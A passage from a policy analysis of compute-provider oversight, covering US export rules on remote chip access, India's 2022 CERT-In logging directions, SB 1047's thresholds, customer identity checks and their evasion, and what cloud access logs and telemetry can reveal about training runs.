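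The exporter must obtain a description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures and send it to BIS. The procedures should keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programs and organizations on US blacklists. The exporter must also list the intended remote users of rented compute who are located in, or have a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

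If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify the recipient's commitment not to transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. The exporter must also verify the recipient's commitment not to give a prohibited party remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

The rule mentions neither access logs nor IP addresses. It relies on a description of procedures and a list of expected customers, both supplied before the chips leave the United States, so the list won't include customers who sign up later. The commitment about weights is even harder to check without logs, and providers may not record by default when files are copied out of storage. BIS says it will confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include requesting logs. But the data center would be in China or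 Macau, where BIS can't easily inspect anything, and the logs would come from the company under suspicion.

These conditions also apply only to companies that want a license, so a Chinese data center that gets its chips some other way has made no commitments to BIS.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS guidance earlier in 2026 had addressed the related problem of sales to Chinese companies' foreign branches. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes the control as based on the buyer's identity, wherever the buyer operates. "D:5" is the export regulations' label for the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The law firm advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners. Genuine data center operators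 could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

That notice came in November. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting from data centers in third countries. BIS also credited the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual origin for an export rule. The agency issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies.

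*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added section 744.24 to the export regulations and took effect on November 19, 2026. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data center that will provide a significant amount of compute to certain customers. These customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS decides on applications case by case. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

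Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export regulations' measure of chip power. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The threshold also applies across "linked data centers" that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips between buildings.

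Suppose a data center in Norway buys 2,000 H100s for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. The original sale needed no license under section 744.24 if the seller had no reason to expect the rental. But the change of use brings the Norwegian operator under the rule, and it must get a license itself. The same would be true if the Singapore company were an independent reseller with Chinese customers, since the rule also covers indirect access, so the operator has to check both who owns its customers and whom they resell to.

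Data centers that were already providing this much compute to such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and could still revise it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable" and suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule adds up compute across linked sites.

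### Due diligence without a logging clause

BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, even indirectly. This goes further than the license test, which depends on where the customer is headquartered. A company based in London with a Chinese minority shareholder might need no license, but BIS would still expect the data center to find out about the shareholder. The 2024 proposal set a threshold of 25 percent ownership or substantial control, but BIS's summary of the new rule gives no percentage.

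The summary does not mention access logs or IP addresses either, and neither does BIS's explanation of the new license requirement. Both cover who owns the customer and how much compute it gets. General export law separately requires companies to keep transaction records for five years. Those records would normally be contracts, invoices and license papers, and it would be hard to justify treating every login to a rented machine as part of an export transaction.

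Logs may matter anyway because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. If a customer's papers show only Singaporean owners but its administrators connect from Shenzhen every working day, the logs are a warning that the operator would be unwise to ignore. This gives operators a reason to examine the logs they have, but it also gives less scrupulous operators a reason to keep few logs. A rule that expressly required logs would have removed that option.

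The new rule also leaves a gap for chips in the United States. Its license requirement applies to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers abroad, so it does not cover a chip that an American company buys and installs in Virginia. Older guidance on cloud computing, which Wiley says the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn, still seems to let the company rent that chip to a Chinese customer. As a result, a data center in Norway may now have to investigate a customer that a data center in Virginia could accept with few questions under export law, unless the customer is on a blacklist or has a prohibited use in mind. The 2021 order was written for American providers like the one in Virginia.

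BIS used the same rule to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced.

### India's 2022 directions

India has put a broad record-keeping duty into force. On April 28, 2022, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, issued directions to data centers, cloud companies, and providers of virtual servers and VPNs. They must record each customer's validated name, address and contact number, the dates of service, the purpose for hiring it, and the customer's "ownership pattern". They must also record the IP addresses customers use, and the email address, IP address and time used at sign-up. Providers must keep all of these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

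The directions separately require companies to keep logs of their computer systems for a rolling 180 days and to hand them over when CERT-In orders it. India avoided the ambiguity in SB 1047 by setting different retention periods for identity records and system logs. An investigator who arrives after a year may learn who rented a server and what its IP address was, but the provider may already have deleted the record of what the customer's account did.

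VPN companies objected most strongly, because many of them sell their service on a promise not to keep logs. ExpressVPN, Surfshark, NordVPN and Proton VPN all removed their physical servers from India in 2022. Several still offered Indian IP addresses through servers in other countries, such as Singapore. The responsible minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had said that companies unwilling to follow the rules could leave. CERT-In did exempt VPNs that companies run for their own staff, and it moved the deadline for validating customers' details from June to September 2022.

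The large cloud companies stayed in India, although trade associations representing many of them protested, particularly about a separate duty to report security incidents within six hours. A cloud company with data centers and corporate customers in India has far more to lose by leaving than a VPN company with a few rented servers. The cloud company's business customers also expect it to know who they are. SnTHostings, a small Indian hosting company, challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court, arguing that they invaded customers' privacy and cost too much for a firm of its size.

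The Indian government still had some power over the VPN companies after they left. Around the start of 2025, Apple and Google removed several VPN apps from their Indian app stores after the authorities issued an order citing the 2022 directions.

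## Which customers are covered and how they are identified

The 2024 US proposal covered every foreign customer of an American provider, including those on free trials. SB 1047 would instead have covered customers of any nationality who used enough computing to train a covered model. Coverage under the November 2026 export rule depends on both a much lower computing threshold and the location of the customer's headquarters.

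### Converting the thresholds into chips

In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a covered model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the smallest regulated cluster had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, that cluster would reach the threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Real training runs don't keep chips fully busy. At 40 percent of peak speed, the same cluster would need about 29 days.

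The number of chips in such a cluster depends on numerical precision. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they process shorter numbers faster but less exactly. The bill counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying a length. Nvidia's published peak speeds for the H100 give very different answers:

| Number format | Peak operations per second, one H100 | H100s needed for 10^20 per second |
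|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 6.7 × 10^13 | about 1,500,000 |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | about 51,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^15 | about 25,000 |

Sparsity is a shortcut that doubles peak speed if half the numbers in certain positions are zero. Developers mostly train with 16-bit numbers and sometimes with 8-bit ones, but "theoretical maximum" seems to mean the speed in the fastest format, even if nobody trains with it.

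Heim and Egan expected 48,000 H100s to complete a 10^26-operation training run in 60 days. A cluster with only those chips would have less than half the capacity needed to fall under the bill at 16 bits, and slightly too little at 8 bits. The bill would have covered it only if sparsity were counted. Otherwise, the operator could have rented out enough computing power to train a covered model without any duty to ask who the customer was.

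The requirement that training cost more than $100 million adds another uncertainty. At 16 bits and 40 percent of peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $350 million at Heim and Egan's price of $5 an hour. If the price falls below about $1.42 an hour, the cost is less than $100 million and the model is not covered. The bill left the developer to assess the cost from average market prices, so the provider would have had to guess its customer's estimate.

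Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, had a lower threshold. A developer that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, and spent more than $10 million doing so, would have created a new covered model. The smallest regulated cluster could perform that many operations in about nine days at 40 percent of peak speed. A provider can't tell from its bills whether a customer trained a model from scratch or fine-tuned a covered model, so a cautious provider would have applied the lower threshold to every customer.

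Total processing performance (TPP), the unit in the export rule, avoids most of the problem that a chip's speed depends on the precision used. TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, using the bit length that gives the highest result. Speedups from sparsity are not counted. For the H100, 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 both come to about 15,800. The rule's threshold of 12,000,000 therefore equals about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

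SB 1047's minimum cluster is about 130 times as large as the BIS export rule's, measured at 16 bits. A customer with 760 H100s, about the BIS minimum, would need more than ten years to reach the California threshold of 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak speed. In 90 days it could perform about 2.3 × 10^24, roughly one forty-third of that threshold, for about $8 million at $5 per chip per hour. BIS justifies its lower minimum by referring to "training or running" advanced models, and running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. The export rule therefore covers many customers that could not train a frontier model on the chips they rent.

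### Telling when a customer crosses a threshold

To apply SB 1047, a provider would have needed a running total for each customer. Bills show how many chips the customer had and for how long, but not how hard the chips worked. Suppose a customer reserves 60,000 H100s for 60 days. It uses all of them for 20 days and only 20,000 for the other 40. The provider could calculate the total in several ways:

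- from the hours reserved, at 40 percent of peak speed: 1.2 × 10^26 operations
- from the hours used, at 40 percent: 6.8 × 10^25
- from the hours used, at full speed: 1.7 × 10^26

The customer is above the threshold on the first and last calculations and below it on the second. The bill's official digest describes the trigger as computing that a customer "utilizes", which favors counting hours used. The provider must still choose a utilization rate. Power readings would help, since busy chips draw more electricity than idle ones. A provider that assumed full speed would flag some customers at only 40% of the threshold, which seems tolerable if the only consequence is an identity check.

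The digest gives no time limit for adding up a customer's use either. A company that kept 5,000 H100s busy with only small jobs would reach 10^26 operations after about 19 months. Computing spread over that long is arguably not "sufficient to train a covered model" in any practical sense, but a provider would have had to set a time limit itself.

The export rule is easier to apply because its threshold measures capacity instead of accumulated use. A data center can calculate that capacity before the customer logs in by multiplying the number of chips in the contract by each chip's TPP. Idle reserved capacity would presumably count too, since the customer has access to it.

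It is less clear which chips to add together. Morrison Foerster describes "linked data centers" as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to one Chinese company and 400 to another at a linked site. If the threshold applies to all such customers together, the operator has passed 760 and needs a license. The law firm's account supports this reading, since it refers to an "aggregate" total and to companies in the plural. But BIS also refers to access for "an entity", which could mean that the threshold applies to each customer separately. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest.

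The exemption for commercial recommender systems will also be hard to check, because the data center will largely have to take the customer's word for how it uses the chips. A Chinese online shop might say that it needs 5,000 chips to suggest products, and the contract would look the same if it planned to train a language model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024), a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, told the Commerce Department that providers have no means of monitoring what customers run. It was objecting to the proposed reports on AI training, but the same difficulty applies here.

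### Checking a customer, step by step

The 2024 proposal contains the most detailed plan for identifying compute customers, such as a company that wants to rent a cluster from an American provider.

The provider starts by collecting information from every applicant, since it can't yet tell which are foreign. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this would include the details listed in the 2021 order, except for national identification numbers, which the agency considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The draft regulation itself, however, required the full list only from foreign customers and owners, and from everyone else just enough to establish that they were American.

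A foreign company would have to supply more information than an individual would. It would have to give every name it does business under, its principal place of business, the country under whose law it was formed, and the places from which it would use the service. It would also have to name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or has substantial control over it.

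The provider can skip the remaining checks if the customer and all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons". A company formed in Delaware is a U.S. person, and so is anybody located in the United States, whatever their nationality. The provider must use reasonable diligence before accepting a claim to be a U.S. person. A Delaware company with one owner in Dubai who holds 30 percent would still need to be verified. If five people in Dubai each held 20 percent, none of them would count as a beneficial owner unless they had substantial control. The proposal included a request for public comment on how to define substantial control.

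For foreign customers, the provider verifies identity before opening the account. If it relies on documents, such as a passport or a certificate of incorporation, it must decide in advance which ones to accept and how to check that they are valid. It can also use other methods, such as looking the company up in a commercial database, or combine the two. The draft prescribed no particular method and required only that the provider reach a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If a company's documents left doubts, the provider would have to look into the people behind it, including those who sign on its behalf.

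For customers whose identity remains in doubt, the provider's program must state when it will refuse an account, when it will close an existing one, and what the customer may do while checks continue. The draft mentions restricted permissions and closer monitoring. Allowing access during checks fits poorly with the requirement to verify customers before opening an account, and the agency asked for comments on whether to allow any access before verification. The answer matters for AI training because a customer with a large enough cluster could finish a 29-day run while the provider was still waiting for a missing certificate.

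Each year, the provider would report how many foreign accounts remained unverified. For each account, it would give the opening date, a plan for completing the checks, and a date for closing the account if the checks failed. It would also explain how it would stop the same people from signing up again. Legitimate customers who failed the checks would need a way to seek redress.

Checks would continue after the account opened. Customers would have to tell the provider about new beneficial owners, and the provider would periodically confirm that its information was still accurate. Without these updates, someone could avoid the checks by buying a company that had already passed them.

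Under the proposal, resellers would run their own identification programs, though an American reseller could adopt its supplier's program by agreement. If the reseller was foreign, the American supplier would have to give the government a copy of the reseller's program within ten days of a request. If the supplier knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, the supplier would have 30 days to end the relationship. The proposal did not treat an American provider's foreign subsidiary as a U.S. provider, so a subsidiary that rented out its own machines abroad might have no such duties.

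The supplier would therefore know how a reseller checks customers without necessarily knowing who they are. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that the owner of the machines may have no reason to hold the final customer's contact or payment details. Resellers guard their customer lists as valuable assets, partly because a supplier that had the list could approach the customers directly.

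### Shell companies and hired directors

The 25 percent ownership threshold comes from banking. A US bank must identify a company's beneficial owners, but it can generally rely on the company's own statement unless it knows something that casts doubt on that statement. The bank checks the named owner's identity but does not usually check that this person owns the company, so a paid stand-in with a genuine passport may well pass.

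The firms that set up companies are also supposed to check identities. To test how well they do this, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers in a field experiment, *Global Shell Games*, published in 2012. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms around the world, asking for help in forming a company. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. The study is old and did not test banks' own checks, but it suggests that someone who wanted to rent chips through an untraceable company could probably find a firm to create one.

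The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training an AI model on about 300 servers that the engineers' employer had rented there. The employer had first signed the rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. It then set up a Malaysian company with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

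If each server held the usual eight chips and they were H100s, the customer had about 2,400 chips, roughly three times the threshold in the later export rule. A provider that checked only the directors' passports would have recorded the customer as Malaysian. To find the Chinese developer, it would have had to ask who owned the offshore parent and get an honest answer. Asking who would bring the data might have worked better.

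Some Chinese companies did not need to hide their identity. In November 2025 the Journal described a deal in which the Indonesian telecom company Indosat bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for use by INF Tech, a start-up based in Shanghai. Better identity checks would not have affected the deal, because everyone involved knew who the customer was and US export rules did not forbid the rental. Under the 2026 rule, the same arrangement would need a license, since the chips come to about seven times the threshold and the customer is headquartered in China.

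Intermediaries can make customers harder to identify. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products, was helping Chinese companies get around export controls. Megaspeed had once been part of a Chinese gaming company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that anyone had diverted the chips. With a company like this, an investigator has to check separately who owns the intermediary and who rents from it.

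BIS has since added a control that depends much less on ownership. The November 2026 rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule is blunt because it also affects ordinary local buyers with no connection to China. But an exporter can establish a data center's location far more easily than who owns or controls its customers.

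### Dividing an order between providers

A customer can also stay below a threshold by renting from several companies. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of four unconnected data centers. It has 2,800 chips, but none of the operators reaches 760, so none needs a license for this customer under the remote-access rule. Egan and Heim propose that providers compare customer lists, but the developer could evade this check by using a different shell company for each rental, since the names would not match.

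Slow connections between sites limit how far a customer can split an order for a large training run. Developers can divide experiments and smaller training runs between sites without much loss. Running a finished model is also easier to divide, because each site can keep its own copy and answer its own users' requests. This makes order splitting a more serious weakness in the export rule than in SB 1047, since the export rule is also meant to cover running models.

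If a developer had split a training run of 10^26 operations evenly between two providers, neither would have seen a customer cross SB 1047's main threshold. The developer could have saved the partly trained weights halfway through, copied them to the second provider's cluster and continued training there. The bill did require operators to assess whether a prospective customer intended to train a covered model, but a developer trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to disclose that intention.

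### What the checks would cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 American firms. The low figure is a core group of infrastructure providers. The high one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the agency admitted that most of these probably don't resell cloud services. It estimated the costs to each firm as follows, with the yearly totals for certification and reporting added up from its separate figures for managers and lawyers:

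| Task | Cost per firm |
|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $1,806, once |
| Writing an identification program | $9,440, once |
| Checking new foreign customers | $3,894 to $38,940 a year |
| Updating the program | $4,872 to $39,624 a year |
| Certifying it to the government | $1,729 to $3,617 a year |
| Teaching foreign resellers the rules | $15,730, once, if the firm has any |
| Processing reports on resellers and AI training | $4,084 to $11,000 a year, if needed |

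A firm without foreign resellers or AI training to report would spend about $11,000 to set up its program and between $10,500 and $82,000 a year to run it. The agency estimated the yearly cost for the whole industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million, including one-time costs spread over ten years. The range is this wide mostly because the agency knew little about how many firms were involved.

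The estimate for checking customers assumes that each firm opens 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year and that a manager needs 20 minutes for each, at a cost of $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought this was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. At those prices, a firm that opens 1,000 accounts a year would pay $500,000 to $4.5 million annually.

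The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for this work, and a bank's review of a corporate client covers much more than the proposal required. The bank figures therefore seem too high for someone renting a single small server, but 20 minutes also looks too short for a foreign company with several layers of owners, the kind of customer that worries the government most.

The coalition also disputed the number of firms. It argued that the proposal's definition of infrastructure was so vague that it might include blogging platforms and cloud storage. Census data listed more than 17,000 firms in the industry category the coalition considered the best match. Like ITIF, it observed that providers would have to check Americans too, so counting only foreign accounts understates the work.

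The coalition, whose members are mostly small or medium-sized businesses, expected the unclear rules to lead large providers to check more than they had to and to leave small ones in constant legal uncertainty. The proposal listed no steps that would guarantee compliance, and a violation could bring a civil penalty of $250,000. For a small host, one penalty could exceed several years of the estimated compliance costs.

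The coalition also predicted that checks would drive both American and foreign customers away from American providers and discourage people from using services that protect them online, such as proxies. It complained that the agency had not counted these losses, and the impact analysis does measure only staff time. The coalition gave no estimate with its complaint either, so the size of any loss is unknown.

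The Bureau of Industry and Security considered excluding small firms but decided against it, arguing that attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network, so an exemption would defeat the purpose of the rule. This argument is persuasive for hacking, where one cheap server may be enough and a criminal would soon learn which hosts were exempt. To reduce the burden, the agency would instead let each provider fit its program to its size and risks, let resellers use a supplier's program, and give firms about a year to comply. A provider that set up a program to deter abuse could also apply for an exemption from the identity checks, although the Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought that qualifying would probably be more work than checking customers.

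The agency said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits, but that cyberattacks were undoubtedly costly. The coalition replied that the cost of attacks does not show how many of them identity checks would prevent.

The dispute is largely about small accounts. For a customer spending $350 million on a training run, even a $4,500 review adds only about a thousandth of one percent to the bill, and a provider has only a few such customers to review. The coalition asked for standards that account for how much computing power a service offers. A computing threshold would exempt most of its members' small customers, but also the hackers on cheap rented servers whom the 2021 order was written to catch.

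## What access logs record and what they miss

Large compute providers log most commands that change rented infrastructure, but far less of what a customer does inside the rented machines. A provider may therefore know to the second when a training cluster started but have no log entry for the training itself.

### From a request to a stored entry

Customers give commands through a website, a command-line program or their own software. All three send the same kind of request to the provider's application programming interface (API), the set of commands its systems accept.

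When an engineer requests 64 machines, the engineer's software signs the request with a secret key. The provider checks the signature to identify the account, then checks whether that account has permission to start machines. If it does, the provider starts them and writes a log entry. The provider can also log refused requests, along with the reason for the refusal. A run of refusals in the middle of the night may mean that somebody is testing what a stolen key can do.

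According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, the time in an entry comes from the AWS machine that handled the request. Customers therefore can't backdate a command by changing their own computers' clocks. Entries reach storage after a delay, usually 3 to 20 minutes at Microsoft. CoreWeave writes its storage logs in bundles and warns that entries may be out of order, so an investigator has to sort them by time before reconstructing events.

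The following entry is made up, but its fields follow AWS's own sample of a command that starts a machine.

| Field | Made-up value | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | March 14, 2026, 03:09:12 UTC | When the request finished |
| Account | 111122223333 | Which customer to look up in the identity files |
| Role | "TrainingAdmin", session "jlee" | Which set of permissions the user had |
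| Login | Session began at 03:02:40, password only | That nobody entered a second code, such as one from a phone |
| Source IP address | 203.0.113.24 | Where the connection came from |
| Software | AWS command-line program | That the user typed the command or ran a script |
| Action | RunInstances | That the user asked for new machines |
| Resource | 64 machines with eight AI chips each, in Virginia | How much compute the customer gained |
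| Result | No error, 64 machine identifiers | That the command worked |

Some of these fields are weaker evidence than they look. Several people may share the role, and in many setups whoever opens the session chooses its name, so a session named "jlee" may not have been opened by anyone called Lee. The customer's own program fills in the software field and can put anything in it.

The IP address in a log entry may not be the customer's. If one AWS service sends a request to another on the customer's behalf, the entry contains the service's name instead of an address. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* lists similar cases, in which the word "private" or a generic label replaces the address. An engineer can also log in to one small rented machine and start the whole cluster from there. The entry then contains the small machine's address, and the investigator has to find out who was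 connected to that machine when the request was made.

### Defaults at the three largest clouds

The three largest providers automatically log changes to infrastructure, and customers can't turn this logging off. The main descriptions of it are AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor* and Google Cloud's overview.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
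|---|---|---|---|
| Logged automatically | Management events, such as starting machines or creating users | Creating, changing and deleting resources, and some other actions | Changes to resources and permissions |
| How long the customer can retrieve it | 90 days | 90 days | 400 days |
| Off until the customer turns it on | Reading and writing stored files | Operations inside a resource, such as fetching a password or querying a database | Looking up settings, and most reading and writing of the customer's data |
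| How long the optional logs last | As long as the customer stores them | Up to 12 years, if the customer pays | 30 days, unless the customer chooses another period |

The retention periods for Google come from Google Cloud's description of its log storage. If someone discovered a harm four months after a developer rented its cluster, only Google's default log would still contain the command that started the machines. Microsoft says it deletes entries after 90 days and has no other log of who created a resource. AWS's guide describes a limit only on what customers can look up, so AWS may have older copies itself. An AWS search also covers only one account in one region at a time, so a search in Virginia misses machines in Oregon.

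Providers differ in whether they log read-only commands, such as a request for a list of users. Intruders often run many of these before changing anything. Microsoft doesn't typically log them, and Google doesn't by default. AWS's documentation is inconsistent. According to the guide, the default history contains management events in general, but according to the FAQ, it contains only those that create, change or delete something.

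Google says it leaves data access logs off because they can be very large. AWS may charge extra for them. If a training job runs on 1,000 machines and each reads 100 stored files a minute, a full log would grow by 144 million entries a day. Almost all the entries would be routine, but one might show someone copying out the finished weights.

### Specialist GPU clouds and bare metal

Many AI developers rent from smaller companies that specialize in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. These companies' logs are less uniform. Lambda's *Access and security* describes an automatic log that is kept for six months, twice as long as the default at AWS or Microsoft. It includes the launch and end of each cluster, new SSH keys, and changes to the firewall and users' roles. But the page doesn't mention IP addresses, which Executive Order 13984 and SB 1047 both specifically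 called for.

Thunder Compute, a small GPU cloud, records only four fields in each log entry: who acted, what happened, some details and the time. An IP address, if recorded, would have to be in the details field. The log has no entries from before the day the company introduced the feature. Verda, another GPU cloud, lets a project's owner and administrators view the past 90 days of its log.

These companies may still collect IP addresses, as providers normally do, but keep them in a website or fraud-prevention log that customers never see. An investigator would then have to match two sets of records by account and time.

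CoreWeave's customers mostly work through Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. CoreWeave's *Backfill historical logs with LogCLI* gives a retention period of three months for Kubernetes audit logs, but only seven days for logs from the platform and customers' applications. CoreWeave offers audit logs for stored files to customers that ask its support team for access, and the logs go into a storage area that the customer manages and pays for. Turning these logs on for a whole organization covers reads and writes only in storage areas created afterward, unless the customer also turns them on for each older one. A developer could therefore believe it was logging all access to its weights when reads and writes in the storage area that held them were not being logged.

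A provider can record less about bare-metal machines than about virtual ones. With virtual machines, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's operating system and can measure how busy the machine is. On bare metal, the provider has no such software and has to rely on its ordering system, the network and the power supply. It can still log who ordered the computer and when it handed over, restarted or erased it. A one-year rental could produce a handful of these entries and then almost nothing until the customer left.

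### Inside the rented machine

When an engineer logs in to a running machine by SSH, the machine's operating system checks the key and usually records the login in a file on the same machine. The customer controls this file and can edit or delete it, and it disappears with the machine unless somebody copies it elsewhere. Lambda's list of logged events includes adding an SSH key to the account, but not using one to log in.

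However, the provider carries the traffic, and Heim and colleagues point out that providers measure the data going into and out of a cluster and sometimes bill for it. SSH encrypts the content of a session but not the addresses at either end. Network records could show that 203.0.113.24 was connected to a cluster for two hours and that 900 gigabytes, roughly the size of a large model's weights, left during that time, but not which engineer was connected or what the data was.

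How much a provider can see of a customer's jobs depends on who runs the scheduler. If the developer installs a scheduler on its own machines, the list of jobs stays with the developer. Even a commercial scheduling platform may have a separate log. NVIDIA's *Audit Logs API* describes one for Run:ai that only system administrators with organization-wide permissions can read. CoreWeave, by contrast, runs the part of Kubernetes that receives customers' requests and keeps the audit log of those requests. A training job submitted as a Kubernetes request should appear in that log.

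Encryption further limits what a provider can see. Lu (2025) explains in *Compute Monitoring* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all encrypt stored data and let customers hold the keys, in which case the provider has only scrambled files. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while a chip is working on it, because the chip has to unscramble it first. Confidential computing protects it by doing the work in an isolated part of the hardware that the provider's staff can't look into. In Amazon's version, Lu writes, maintenance staff can run only a short list of commands, none of which can reach customer data.

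The customer's dealings with the provider remain visible. A developer that uses confidential computing still has to request machines, and the log records the account, time and IP address for that request, as it does for any other customer. However, the provider cannot check later what the machines were running.

Heim and colleagues see a more constructive use for the same hardware, which can produce a signed statement about the software it ran. A developer could use this statement to prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had not trained on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

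### Logging "each" action

SB 1047's duty to log "each access or administrative action" wasn't limited to commands to the provider's control plane. The big clouds already log most of those commands automatically, so a duty limited to them would mainly have meant keeping the entries longer.

A Lambda customer can let a colleague into a cluster by writing the colleague's key to a file on each machine. This is an administrative action in the ordinary sense, because it changes who has access, but the provider could log it only by running its own software inside the customer's machines. Customers would object because that software could expose their code and data, and a customer with full control of a machine could switch it off.

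Providers could instead send all remote logins through a gateway that checks the user's account and then passes the encrypted session along. The log would contain the account, the IP address, and each session's start and end times, but none of the commands. This would give investigators much of what they want without inspecting customers' work. The log would miss some remote control, because a rented machine can also connect outward to another computer and take commands from there. Blocking every outward connection would interfere with ordinary work, such as downloading software and data.

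"Access" is just as hard to define. If it includes reading a stored file, the training job above produces its 144 million entries a day. If it doesn't, the duty doesn't cover copying weights out of storage, which is perhaps the most important kind of access. A better-drafted rule would list the events that count: changes to machines and permissions, logins, remote connections, and transfers out of the cluster above a certain size.

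A logging rule would also have to allow for entries that have no useful IP address or that arrive late. Google keeps a separate log for changes that its own systems make, such as adding machines when demand rises. No person gives the command, so there is no customer address to record. AWS has a field for entries that are late or incomplete because of a delay or an outage, although it describes outages that stop logging as exceptionally rare. Read literally, SB 1047 would have made each missing entry a violation.

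### Working out what the machines were doing

The gaps in access logs would matter less if providers could tell from other data what a customer's machines were doing. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably do this for the largest jobs without looking at the customer's code or data. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The machines would exchange data with one another in regular patterns but have little contact with the internet. A cluster that answers users' questions would instead have continuous outside traffic that rises and falls during the day.

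In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such measurements to improve their services. In earlier research, classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a computing center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy.

Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would hold in a commercial cloud, because researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5 percent may also be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to the government. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider ask customers what a large job is for, compare the answer with an automatic classification, and have staff review unclear cases.

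They also want providers to watch how fast a customer computes, as well as how much. A developer that splits a training run between two providers to stay below a threshold still needs a frontier-sized cluster at each one, and either provider could notice that.

More recent experiments have used much simpler measurements. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine basic readings once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Collecting these readings does not slow the job down, and they contain nothing about the AI model or its data. Using 1,404 runs, they built a classifier that distinguished training from other jobs with 98.2 percent accuracy. It recognized 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other jobs.

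Even with those figures, the classifier can produce many false alarms. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs and only 100 were training, the classifier would find about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. A provider could reduce the number of false alarms by checking only its largest customers or by raising the classifier's threshold for flagging a job, but it would then miss more training jobs.

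Deliberate disguise made training harder to recognize, in some cases much harder. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested several disguises and found that they also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent. Even the smallest of those slowdowns, applied to a whole frontier run that would otherwise cost $350 million, would add about $137 million to the developer's costs.

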